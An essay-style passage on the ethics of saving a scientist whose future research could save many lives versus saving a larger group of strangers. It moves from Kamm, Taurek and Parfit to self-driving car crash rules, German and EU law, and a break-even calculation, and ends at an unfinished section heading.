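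Kamm's rule is that a person's abilities may count if they help to distribute the resource to others who need it. Besides the river case, she describes a fast runner who could carry a share of a drug to another patient if he were given it. The rule allows a rescuer to favour the runner but not the doctor, whose patients need his skills rather than a share of the drug. It clearly excludes the scientist, but it also excludes the surgeon in the train crash, because the other passengers need her to operate on them rather than to share whatever the rescuer used to treat her.

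One response is to describe the resource more broadly. In a commentary that Brock discusses, the philosopher James Griffin suggested that we should aim to distribute all medical resources well, including doctors. That would allow the rescuer to treat the surgeon first. But Griffin was thinking of a doctor who would save scores of people over many years, so his suggestion applies far beyond a single emergency. And if medical resources include doctors, it is hard to see why they would exclude medical researchers.

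A different rule would count indirect benefits only if they serve the function of the resource. Someone who makes influenza vaccines could then get the vaccine before someone who runs a laundry, because making the vaccines also helps prevent influenza. But the rule would count a dying scientist's research only if she was studying the disease that was killing her, and that difference seemed not to matter in the cystic fibrosis case. The rule also brings back the problem of describing what a resource is for.

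A more promising rule is based on whom the decider is already responsible for helping. A rescuer at a train crash should try to help everyone in it. The passengers have claims on him before he knows that any of them is a surgeon, and treating her first lets him meet as many of those claims as he can. The scientist's future patients have no comparable claim on a bystander near a railway line. This rule does not rank the surgeon above other people or depend on how anyone describes the resource. Du Toit and Millum could accept something like it, since they allow that a promise or a professional role may oblige someone to ignore indirect benefits, though not because the benefits are indirect.

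The rule would still allow priority for some scientists. If a scientist was ill on a quarantined ward and could finish a treatment in time to save the other patients there, the doctors in charge could treat her first. That seems right, because she is in the same position as the surgeon on the train.

It is harder to explain why a rescuer should be responsible only for the people in the emergency. Voorhoeve suggested to Kamm that people normally divide responsibility, so that each can concentrate on using their own resources well and leave other patients to other people. Kamm did not think this explained her judgment, because she still thought a doctor should get no priority for treatment even if he would go straight on to operate on five people whom only he could save. But if nobody else can save those five, they gain nothing from being left to other people, so a bystander who knows this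 needs another reason to disregard them.

The rule also leads to different choices depending on who is deciding. Like Persad and du Toit, Brock thinks officials who set budgets have more reason than doctors to consider indirect economic benefits. Similarly, a bystander may have no responsibility for future patients, but a health ministry has to plan for people who will fall ill in ten years, so the scientist's patients are already among those it is supposed to protect.

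## Whether the number of lives counts at all

The strongest reason to save the strangers instead of the scientist is that there are more of them. The strongest reason to save her also depends on numbers, since her work matters mainly because of how many patients it could save. Both arguments fail if, as the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?*, a rescuer has no reason to prefer one group just because it is larger.

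### David and the five

Taurek took Foot's case of the scarce drug, which could save either one patient or five others, and named the one patient David. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance of living. He thought this was the best way to show equal concern for everyone, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five. He did not claim that every rescuer must toss a coin, and Muñoz (2024) explains in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek seems to have thought a rescuer may simply choose either group.

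People who would save the five usually add "other things being equal". Taurek describes facts that, in their view, could reverse the choice. The one person, David, might be close to discovering a wonder drug or negotiating a lasting peace, or the five might be very old or severely impaired. Taurek doesn't make these exceptions himself, because they depend on asking which deaths would be the worse outcome, and he refuses to compare the deaths in that way. His own exceptions depend on the rescuer's relation to David. The rescuer might owe David the drug because he promised it to him or is his doctor. If the rescuer simply knows David and likes him, Taurek thinks he may save David but doesn't have to.

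Taurek used this last exception against his opponents, many of whom would agree that a rescuer may save someone he likes. But an army doctor who owes a drug to five soldiers may not give it to a foreign acquaintance just because he likes the acquaintance better. If everyone had a duty to save the larger group, liking David wouldn't excuse a rescuer from that duty either.

Taurek then supposed that David owns the drug. Few people would say that David must hand it over and die. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek thought that if David may save himself, then someone else who owned the drug may give it to David rather than to the five.

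Taurek's deepest argument is that different people's losses don't add up. Each of the five stands to lose his life, but the other four deaths would not make his loss any greater, and nobody would suffer five times what David would. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire instead of one, because together they are worth more to him. With people, he cares about what each would lose by dying, not about losing something he values himself.

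### What a rescue costs the rescuer

Derek Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people may give special weight to their own lives and to the people they love. David may keep his drug because he would die without it. A rescuer who has never met any of the six loses nothing by saving the five, so he doesn't have David's excuse.

In Parfit's other example, even if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, it does not follow that a third person may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted that it does follow, unless the third person has a special obligation. Most people would find Taurek's conclusion harder to believe than a duty to save the five.

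Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that Taurek's second argument depends heavily on David owning the drug. If David and five other sick people had found it by chance in the wilderness, he might well think it selfish to insist on having all of it. Lawlor also points out that an act can be permissible without being the best one. Even if a rescuer may save David, saving the five could still be better because there are more of them.

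Parfit answers the argument about losses by pointing out that someone who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than someone who has one, although he never feels all fifty at once. If pains at different times can add up, it is hard to see why pains in different people cannot. Taurek could accept that the total is larger and still deny that a larger total is worse, but he would then have to say that a million people suffering is no worse than one person suffering in the same way.

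Taurek drew some of his support from cases with unequal losses, such as one person's severe pain against many people's mild headaches. Parfit showed that someone can put the severe pain first, however many headaches there are, and still think numbers matter when the losses are equal. The person in severe pain might have the more urgent claim even if the headaches added up to a worse outcome. When everyone stands to lose their life, no one's claim is more urgent, so the choice can depend on the numbers.

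### Whether equal concern requires counting

Taurek thought that always saving the larger group showed unequal concern for the people in the smaller one. Parfit thought the opposite: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Kamm supports Parfit's conclusion with an argument about balancing, which Scanlon also uses. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Ben, and tosses a coin to decide. Then Cara turns up next to Ben, so the rescuer can save either Ann or both Ben and Cara. If he still tosses a coin, he does what he would have done without Cara. She can complain that her life has made no difference, although Ann's and Ben's did. To give her life the same significance as theirs, he should let it break the tie and save Ben and Cara.

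Véronique Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, replies on Anscombe's behalf that the rescuer has taken Cara's life into account. Cara's need is one of the things that require him to act, and it would be wrong to leave everyone to die. He ignores only that her side now has two people instead of one, and she can't complain about that unless numbers already matter. Munoz-Dardé accepts that a rescuer might sensibly choose a group because it is larger, but doubts that he has a duty to.

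Kamm also argues from substitution. It is worse if Ben and Cara both die than if only Ben dies. Ann's death would be just as bad as Ben's, so she can take his place in the comparison, and it is worse if Ben and Cara die than if only Ann dies. Muñoz thinks Taurek should deny that one death can replace another in this way. Ann's life and Ben's may be "on a par", meaning neither is worth more but they are not interchangeable, because a loss to Ann is not a loss to Ben. Kamm herself has described moral equals as not substitutable, though she thinks lives on a par can sometimes work like equal quantities in a comparison.

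Muñoz also uses voting rules to test the appeal to equality. Majority rule gives nobody special power, because it doesn't matter which voters hold which preferences. Neither does a unanimity rule, since any voter can block a decision. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule, whereas Taurek's view resembles unanimity, because one person's interest in living is enough to prevent a duty to save the others. A single extra vote breaks a tie under majority rule but need not do so under unanimity. Kamm's argument about balancing assumes that equality requires the extra person to break the tie. Muñoz disagrees, noting that a two-thirds majority rule also treats voters equally without letting one vote break every tie.

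This defends Taurek well against the charge that he treats some people as less than equal, but it gives no reason to share his view. Muñoz himself finds the view extreme, "bordering on incredible", and suspects that no argument from premises both sides could accept will settle the matter.

### Improving one person's chances

In *Save the Five*, Barnett tries to provide such an argument. His premise is that a rescuer should improve one person's chance of survival if he can do so without affecting anyone else.

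In Barnett's example, six strangers numbered one to six need rescuing. Someone has rolled a die, and the person whose number came up goes to a small island while the other five go to a big one. The rescuer has only one ship and doesn't know the result of the roll. Barnett first considers a simpler choice about one person, Alex. One button saves Alex only if his number came up, and the other saves him only if it did not. The rescuer should clearly press the second button, because it gives Alex a 5/6 chance of living instead of 1/6.

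Now suppose the rescuer has the same two buttons for each of the six. If he presses the better button every time, he saves exactly the five people on the big island. Barnett also treats the six choices as a single choice among 64 combinations. The combination that saves the five gives each person a 5/6 chance. Each of the other 63 gives at least one person a 1/6 chance when the rescuer could have given that person 5/6 without changing anyone else's chance. Some of these 63 might still save all six people.

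Taurek accepted something similar for a ship that belongs to everyone on a volcanic island. If nobody knows where they will be during an eruption, they can all agree that the captain should sail to the larger group, since this gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But Taurek thought that people who already lived at the island's thinly populated end could object, because they would know in advance that the policy did not give them an equal chance.

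Someone might therefore accept Barnett's conclusion about the die but think the choice changes once the rescuer knows who is alone on the small island. Barnett asks what the rescuer would have to learn for it to change. It would be strange if his duty to save the five disappeared when he found out that this person came second in an alphabetical list. Seeing a photograph doesn't seem to be enough either. Detailed knowledge of the six people's lives might make a difference, but rescuers rarely know strangers that well. A rescuer who learns that one of them is close to a cure has learned something important, but mostly about her patients.

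Barnett's argument makes it much harder to defend a coin toss between strangers. A follower of Taurek could still resist the step from the die to the ordinary case. Barnett assumes that the rescuer's knowledge matters and that of the people in danger does not. But Taurek wanted a justification that each person could accept, and the woman on the small island knows that sending the ship to the big island will leave her with no chance of rescue.

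### Coins and weighted lotteries

Someone who thinks numbers count may still feel that David should have some chance. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between five people and one, but that the rescuer should still save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Parfit also saw a case for the coin toss but thought it was outweighed.

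A weighted lottery is a compromise. In a proportional lottery, each group's chance of being saved is proportional to its size. The rescuer could roll a die and save the one if it shows 1 and the five otherwise, giving the one a 1/6 chance and the five a 5/6 chance. Drawing one of the six names from a hat and saving everyone on that person's side gives the same odds.

Giving the one person a fairer chance saves fewer lives on average. Saving the five always leaves five survivors. A coin toss leaves an average of three, because it saves either five people or one person, with equal probability. The proportional lottery leaves an average of about 4.3.

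Lawlor is sympathetic to weighted lotteries but objects to what they require when the less likely side wins. If one person is in danger on one side and a million on the other, the million will almost certainly win the lottery. But if the one person wins, the rescuer has to let a million people die when he could have saved them.

Lawlor prefers to weigh the value of saving more people against the value of giving everyone a chance. When a rescuer can save either 1,000,000 or 1,000,001 people, saving the larger group gains one life but leaves a million people without any chance, so tossing a coin may be better. When the choice is between one person and a million, the rescuer should save the million. This explains why choosing between one person and two feels difficult and choosing between one and a million does not. Lawlor does not say where the balance changes, so his approach gives little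 guidance for the cases in between.

Lawlor also considers the probability of success. Suppose a rescuer has a 10 percent chance of saving Smith from drowning and a 20 percent chance of saving Jones, but can only try to save one. Trying to save Jones is better for Jones and worse for Smith, so Lawlor thinks Taurek would have to toss a coin, even if the chances were 0.01 percent for Smith and 99.99 percent for Jones. Lawlor thinks a coin toss makes sense when the chances are 19.9 and 20 percent, but not when they are so far apart.

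### Room for the scientist's work

Lawlor calls the case of a patient on the verge of curing cancer a different question, but each of these rules can be applied to it. Suppose all six people are on the track, and the scientist has a 1 in 10 chance of a discovery that would save 100 patients who would otherwise die. Her expected contribution is 10 lives. Counting those lives changes her chance of rescue under two of the rules:

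| Rule | Her chance if only the six people count | Her chance if her expected contribution counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 11/16 |
| Save the larger number | 0 | 1 |

The coin toss gives no weight to her work. If numbers don't count, the number of patients she could save doesn't matter, because none of them would lose more than a stranger on the track. Taurek does let a rescuer favour her if the rescuer owns the drug or ship and owes the others nothing. He wrote that the owners of a rescue ship could save people from another island in order of social importance without violating anyone's rights. But he denied that this would show equal concern, and he said the same about putting medical researchers first on a ship that everyone owned.

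His reasoning about shared ships may support the researchers more than he allowed. An islander who knows he will never be a scientist may not know whether he will be one of the five strangers or one of the 100 patients. If he is equally likely to be any of these 105 people, his chance of being saved is 10 in 105 if the rescuer saves the scientist and 5 in 105 if the rescuer saves the strangers. So he could accept the scientist's priority for his own sake, although the scientist would benefit even more.

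In a proportional lottery, counting the patients reduces each stranger's chance of rescue from 5/6 (about 83 percent) to 5/16 (about 31 percent). Whether this is unfair depends on who holds the extra tickets. If the scientist holds all 11 tickets on her side, she has 11 times as many as a stranger who needs rescue just as badly. That conflicts with Broome's principle, which *Treating Broome Fairly* summarises as "Treat equal claims equally." But if she holds only one, and each patient holds a tenth of a ticket for a 1 in 10 chance of a cure, the strangers would have to object to including the patients in the draw, which brings back the dispute over indirect benefits.

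They could also object to the estimate. If her real chance of success is 1 in 100, her expected contribution is one life, and her chance in the lottery should be 2/7, or about 29 percent, instead of 69 percent. An overconfident forecast would lower the odds for people who had no opportunity to question it.

A more modest proposal would use the scientist's work only to break a tie, such as when there is just one stranger on the other side. Kamm would not let the chance to cure a third person's sore throat decide which of two people to save, and *How to count sore throats* defends that judgment on grounds of fairness. The scientist's patients have much more at stake, but the stranger would lose an even chance of living so that each of them could have a 10 percent chance.

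If the people a scientist may later save are counted, the rule of saving the larger number gives her work the most influence and leaves the five strangers with no chance. But a person can accept that rule and still count only the people on the track. Muñoz notes that Taurek's complaint about favouring researchers might be only that a person's claim to rescue should not depend on indirect effects, which is compatible with counting the people who need rescue. Someone who holds both views will save the five strangers, whatever the scientist might discover.

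## Whether an AI may decide by the same standard as a person

In the cases so far, a person has made the choice. If a machine makes it instead, the strangers have just as much to lose and the scientist's patients just as much to gain. Some people conclude that the machine should follow whatever standard is right for a person. Others would let it count lives without considering whose they are, or would have it leave the choice to a person. Most of this debate is about self-driving cars, because engineers have to decide in advance how the cars will behave in a crash.

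### The case for a single standard

Suppose a signalman ought to turn the trolley away from the five strangers. His reasons are facts about the people on the tracks, such as how many there are, what each would lose and who was already in danger. Those facts stay the same when the railway replaces him with a computer. If the computer let the five die, their families could fairly complain that they had died because a computer had replaced the signalman. The scientist's family could make the same complaint if the signalman should have saved her and the computer did not.

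Act consequentialists have to accept this argument. Someone who agrees with Foot can accept it too, since a company has a duty not to injure people whether it employs drivers or writes software.

Even so, a single standard can require different things of a person and a machine. A rescuer may sometimes favour a friend or put his own survival first. A self-driving car has no friends and no life to protect, so neither permission applies to it, but it does have an owner. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a Mercedes representative at a Paris motor show in 2016 who said that the company's cars would always put their owners first. A bodyguard may not drag a passer-by into the path of a bullet to save his client, and a car that swerves into a pedestrian to save its passengers does something very similar. One could defend the Mercedes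 policy by comparing the car to a bodyguard, but the comparison would not justify swerving into the pedestrian.

Holding an AI to the same standard as a person also requires specifying which person's job it is doing. If Brock is right that officials have more reason than doctors to consider indirect benefits, the same may be true of software that divides ambulances among a city's districts. A self-driving car has the job of the driver in Foot's example.

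Kamm invented a case in 1996 that makes it harder to defend holding an AI and a person to the same standard. As Nyholm describes it, engineers must program a self-driving ambulance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. A human driver who ran someone over to save a patient in the back, or even five, would have done something terrible. But the engineers are choosing a rule for a whole town, before anyone is ill or crossing the road.

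### Counting lives without asking whose they are

Suppose that, over a lifetime, each resident of the town has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying because the ambulance is too slow. If the ambulance never slows down, that risk disappears, but each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being run over and killed by it. Everybody is safer with the fast ambulance. A resident who doesn't know whether he will be a patient or a pedestrian could accept it for his own sake, although it may later kill him.

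Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed to write ethical guidelines for the industry, applied this reasoning to cars in 2017. Its members thought engineers might be justified in programming cars to minimize deaths, provided that this reduced the risk to every road user equally. The program would then have been in the interests even of the people it sacrificed, as long as nobody could yet identify them. The members compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

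A machine has a reason to count lives even if a bystander at a switch is not permitted to, because its engineers decide how it will act before they know who will be on the tracks. The bystander can already see the man on the side track, who has nothing to gain from the trolley's turning.

A rule that gives priority to scientists is harder to justify in this way. It makes scientists safer on every road and cleaners less safe, and both groups know this when the rule takes effect, so nobody can tell a cleaner that he was just as likely to benefit from it.

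But a rule that counts lives does not reduce everyone's risk equally either. Someone who cycles to work alone will be on the smaller side more often than someone who takes a full bus, and has the same complaint as those of Taurek's islanders who live at the thinly populated end. Taken literally, the commission's condition would often rule out counting lives. A weaker condition would require only that everyone's risk fall by some amount, and the priority for scientists might meet it. Suppose the priority adds 1 in a million to the cleaner's yearly risk of dying on the road, while the research it protects reduces his yearly risk of dying of disease by 2 in a million. He is safer with the priority than without it, although the scientists gain more.

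The argument from advance agreement supports counting lives, but it does not show that a machine must ignore what people may go on to contribute. To establish that, its defenders need to show that the machine's estimates would be too unreliable, or that ranking people itself does harm.

They also have to decide what counts as ignoring who people are. Nyholm reports that the philosopher Antti Kauppinen would let a reckless road user bear more of the risk than a careful one, and that Kamm agrees that people in real crashes are not always equally innocent. The commission held that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. A car can follow that rule by detecting where a woman is and what she is doing, such as standing on the pavement, without knowing her age, her job or her value to other people.

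### Leaving the choice to a person

The ethics commission also described a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing. He can steer over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing them. The driver may choose to give up his own life, but a programmer who makes that choice for him gives up someone else's. The commission called the programmer's choice an "external decision", even when it is the right one, and worried that a state which prescribed such decisions would be treating its citizens as unable to make moral choices for themselves.

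The commission also doubted that anyone could write the decision down in advance, because real emergencies depend on details and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. Under German law a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that hears afterwards what happened may decide that he was not culpable. A programmer has to make the judgement before the emergency, without knowing the circumstances.

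Nyholm summarises a related objection from the philosopher John Harris, who thinks a society should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, and that nobody should allow the AI in a car to condemn particular people to death. The same view appears as a heading in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge: "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

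In a car, though, there may be no one else to decide. The car may have no driver, or its driver may have been reading and be unable to take over half a second before a crash. The commission itself wanted engineers to make sudden handovers almost unnecessary, and wanted the car to reach a safe state without human help in an emergency. Hübner and White (2018) argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react in some way to an unavoidable accident, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it follows from the general design of the controls. Always braking in the lane may be a good rule, because other people can predict it, but it is still a rule the engineers chose, and under it the car will hit whoever is in the lane.

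Declining to choose does the most harm in a rescue case. If only the AI can reach the six people on the track, and it declines to choose between the scientist and the strangers, all six die. Even Anscombe would have objected to that. In a diversion case, declining means leaving the switch alone, which many people think a person should do.

When a hospital has an hour to decide who gets a ventilator, or when someone asks a chatbot for advice, a person has time to make the decision, and the system can explain the medical facts or the arguments without picking anyone. But if a program ranks patients by their expected contributions and a tired doctor approves the list with one click, the doctor has accepted responsibility for a choice largely determined by the ranking. To leave the choice to a person, the system would have to stop before producing the list.

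### Which differences matter

The engineers choose before anyone is in danger, which affects both what is right and who is to blame. Unlike a bystander, they can appeal to everyone's interest in a safer road. But they can't excuse a mistake by saying they had only a second to think, as a driver who panics can. In a passage quoted in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin argues that programmers have time to get it right and therefore bear more responsibility when they do not.

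An error in a rule does more harm when many machines copy the rule. A decider who puts the scientist's chance of success at 1 in 10, when it is really 1 in 100, saves an expected 2 lives instead of 5. If every car or hospital program contains that error, 100 choices lose an expected 300 lives. Among 100 separate bystanders, some would probably judge better, and if half of them did, the expected loss would be 150. But a fleet that follows a good rule also repeats its successes, and engineers can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once. After one of its experimental cars collided with a bus in 2016, Google promised to update the software to better predict how buses behave.

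Copying also tends to concentrate the losses on the same people, because every copy of the software gives a person the same low rank, while human bystanders might judge him differently. Anyone who cares about fairness as well as total benefit therefore has a reason to demand more of a shared rule than of a single choice.

A machine might also have more information than a bystander. Thought experiments stipulate the scientist's work, but a machine could discover it by matching a face to a name and the name to a list of publications. Someone who thinks contributions count should welcome this, since better information usually leads to better choices. But the machine would have much more information about some people than about others, and would tend to undervalue those with few records. People would also have a motive to make themselves look important. And no car could recognise a scientist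 in the road unless somebody had collected data about everyone who might step into it. The German commission objected to digital traffic systems that could not safely rule out total surveillance. That objection applies to identifying people at all, regardless of whom the car would then save.

When an AI decides, nobody at the scene answers for the choice, and this mostly affects responsibility. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Nyholm reports that the company offered her family a financial settlement, and that many commentators felt nobody had properly held it to account. That is a serious failure, but it does not affect whether the car should have been braking. The German commission wanted accountability to pass from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules. It compared crash software to an airbag. If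 an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything anyone could reasonably expect to prevent such deaths.

Responsibility can indirectly affect what is right. A company that never has to answer for its errors has less reason to find them, so a regulator might refuse to license a system because nobody is accountable for it, even if its rule would otherwise be acceptable.

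Finally, a ranking can harm people who are never in an accident. If a government announced that cars would protect scientists before cleaners, cleaners would know that the state considered them more expendable. One bystander's private choice does not have this effect. The harm is a reason against the rule itself, regardless of who is to blame for it. Keeping the rule secret would spare cleaners the insult for a while, but it would also prevent them from objecting.

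A hospital's written rules for ventilators have most of these features too. Officials write them in advance, many doctors apply them, and patients may learn what priority they have. The difference between a single choice and a policy therefore matters more here than the difference between a person and a machine. A person writing the rules for an AI should follow the standard that is right for a policymaker, which gives more weight than a bystander's to the reliability of estimates and the effects of ranking people. That standard does not by itself rule out considering contributions, since a policy can do so, as a pandemic plan does when it puts vaccine makers first.

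### Do trolley cases describe real machines?

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for self-driving cars. Philosophers stipulate that one choice will certainly kill five people and the other will certainly kill one, but engineers can only estimate who might be hurt, how badly and with what probability. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore who might go to prison, whereas after a real crash people immediately ask who was responsible.

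Roff, a researcher on technology and security, explains the difference by describing how such a car might work. She expects engineers to use a *partially observed Markov decision process*. Because the car cannot determine the exact state of the world, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A policy selects an action for each belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. After every action, the sensors supply new data and the car updates its belief. This cycle repeats many times during a journey, and no single moment in it corresponds to the bystander's choice at the switch.

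Other critics doubt that the dilemmas will occur. Nyholm reports Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that if a car is working normally and someone is within its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

Geoff Keeling replies that trolley cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas obeys that law exactly, but physicists still learn from it. Similarly, imaginary crashes can help people work out what they think is important, even if no car ever faces one.

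This is a good reply, and Roff's own description of the car suggests how to extend it. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a 10 percent chance of killing each of five people, or swerve, with a 40 percent chance of killing one. Braking leads to 0.5 expected deaths and swerving to 0.4, so a car that minimises expected deaths will swerve. If the engineers count the one person twice because she is a scientist, the weighted total for swerving rises to 0.8 and the car will brake. Somebody still has to decide how much each life counts, even when the outcomes are uncertain.

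The same weights affect ordinary driving. Himmelreich, in an article for a general audience, calls extreme situations a distraction and thinks the hard questions arise at places like crosswalks, where a whole society has to agree on the answers. Himmelreich is probably right about where most of the risk lies, but a car that gave more weight to scientists could favour them there too, by leaving them a little more room every time it passed and slowing down earlier when they stepped off the kerb. Over many journeys this might save more scientists than any rule about crashes, without anyone ever seeing a dilemma.

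Roff also argues that a learning system has to practise, and that it can learn the right response only if someone has already specified what is right. She mentions researchers who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. To teach a car with dilemmas, engineers would have to show it hundreds or thousands of them, each with an agreed answer, but philosophers have not agreed on the answers. Engineers who avoid the subject and treat every death as equally bad have also given an answer, and it may well be the best one available.

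She adds that the problem disappears once people choose a moral theory. If killing is always wrong, the car may not kill anyone, whatever the numbers. If only the total matters, the choice depends on the numbers. This leaves out views between those two, such as Foot's and Thomson's, which trolley cases were invented to examine.

Beard argues in *The problem with the trolley problem* that the cases are irrelevant because they test whether intentions matter, and machines have none. He thinks that harming someone and allowing harm are morally equivalent for a machine. But Foot explained her cases by the duty not to injure people, and a manufacturer can violate that duty even if its car intends nothing. The company's engineers do have intentions, including about whom the car should hit. Beard is more persuasive when he points out that the trolley's brakes have already failed. A self-driving car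 has to monitor its own condition and stop before a fault becomes dangerous, and someone must decide how much risk of failure to accept. More lives probably depend on that decision than on any rule about whom to hit.

### The German rules for unavoidable accidents

The German commission also put prevention first. Its fifth rule requires designers to keep dilemmas from arising, for example by limiting where cars may drive or by improving their sensors and brakes. When an accident is unavoidable, its rules require a car to damage property or injure animals if that will prevent injury to people.

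Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by personal features, which it lists as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The last two parts seem to conflict, since a car may reduce the number of injuries by hitting one person instead of five. The commission's explanation partly reconciles them. It cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency. But if several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thought it reasonable to require the choice that leads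 to the fewest deaths. Its members could not agree on every aspect of this and recommended further study.

This is close to the distinction between diversion cases and rescue cases. It is hard to apply to a car, because the car is the threat. If its brakes fail and it must hit either one person or five, all six could count as already in danger, as they would for Foot's driver, or only those straight ahead could. The commission did not settle which description is right.

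In 2021 Germany added rules for autonomous vehicles to its road traffic act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Section 1e requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

- It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, and gives human life the highest priority.
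- If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

In a Bundestag (German parliament) document explaining the bill, the government based these requirements on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It preferred an abstract rule that programmers could apply because it thought a list of specific dilemmas would always be incomplete. It gave age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics.

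The act also requires a human "technical supervisor", who must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve unusual manoeuvres, such as driving through a traffic light that is stuck on red. This supervision would not let a person make the choice in an emergency, because the vehicle has to deal with sudden problems by itself. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must come to a safe stop.

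Neither the commission's rules nor the act mentions future contributions. The government's list of personal characteristics contains only examples, so a scientist's occupation very probably counts as one, and a program that protected her because of her job would then be illegal. It would be a weak defence that the program was counting her patients' lives, not her characteristics, because the act is about people whom the vehicle endangers, and the patients' danger comes from a disease. The act is less clear about numbers. A system designed to reduce damage would presumably hit fewer people if it could, but the act does not state that five lives come before one.

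### The EU's AI Act and the developers' own rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies more directly to hospital software than to the case of the scientist on the track. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned some forms of social scoring. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A hospital that used people's careers and tax records to calculate their value to society, and then refused ventilators to those with low scores, could well violate the ban. A program that only checked whether a patient was an intensive-care nurse probably would not, because it would not have scored anyone's behaviour over time.

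The act permits software for emergency patient triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, but classes it as high-risk. Developers will therefore have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the act lists as high-risk, including triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. None of these duties determines which patient should come first, or whether a surgeon's future patients may count in that decision.

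In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its language models should behave, OpenAI told them to consider its goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to act directly for humanity's benefit unless someone instructs them to. A model that followed this could discuss Godwin's argument with a user, but could not treat his first premise, that people ought to do as much good as they can, as a reason to act on its own.

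Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives reasons for caution that resemble the differences between a bystander and a policy. Claude often cannot check what people tell it, and copies of a model are likely to repeat the same mistakes because they share the same parameters. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions but do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things, much as Foot put the duty not to injure before the duty to aid. For less extreme choices, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how severe a harm would be and how many people it would affect. The number of people therefore carries some weight, but neither company's document assigns a weight to what one of them might go on to contribute.

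## Whether future contributions can be estimated

Anyone who counts the scientist's future patients has to estimate how many there will be. That requires evidence about her project and about other people working on the same problem. A fair comparison also requires an estimate of what the strangers would contribute.

### The break-even point

Suppose that the scientist's death would delay a cure by D years with probability p, and that the cure will save R lives a year. Her work is then worth p × D × R expected lives. Saving her also saves her own life, while saving n strangers saves n lives. If everything else that people would contribute comes to the same total on both sides, saving her does more good only if

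p × D × R > n − 1

Suppose an AI must choose between saving five strangers and saving one researcher whose cure would save 100,000 lives a year. Let p be the probability that her death would delay the cure by a month, which would cause about 8,333 deaths. Since saving her already saves one life, her work must be worth more than four expected lives to outweigh the five strangers. The break-even value of p is therefore 4 ÷ 8,333, or about 0.05 percent. At a p of 0.1 percent, her work is worth 8.3 expected lives and saving her saves more lives in expectation, while at 0.01 percent it is worth 0.8 and saving the five does.

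Her expected contribution is proportional to p, so overestimating p tenfold also overestimates the value of her work tenfold. In this example, that raises the estimate from below four lives to above four. If p were really 10 percent, a tenfold error would not matter, because her work would be worth 833 lives and even a tenfold underestimate would give 83. Errors in D and R affect the total as much as errors in p. Overestimating each of the three by a factor of 2.2 makes the total more than ten times too high.

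On these figures the cure saves a life about every five minutes. Saving the scientist is therefore better if her death would delay the cure by more than 21 minutes on average, counting the cases in which it would cause no delay. That is a short delay, so for a disease this deadly her defenders have a good case. But if the cure would save only 100 people a year, p would have to be above 48 percent. With the deadlier disease, p would have to be above about 12 percent if there were 1,000 strangers, and no probability would be high enough if there were 10,000.

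The value of p is lower than the scientist's chance of finding the cure if a rival might finish just as soon. R is usually the easiest of the three to estimate because health agencies count deaths, but a new drug saves only the patients who get it. Estimating p and D requires predicting her career and what other scientists would do without her.

### Predicting lives and careers

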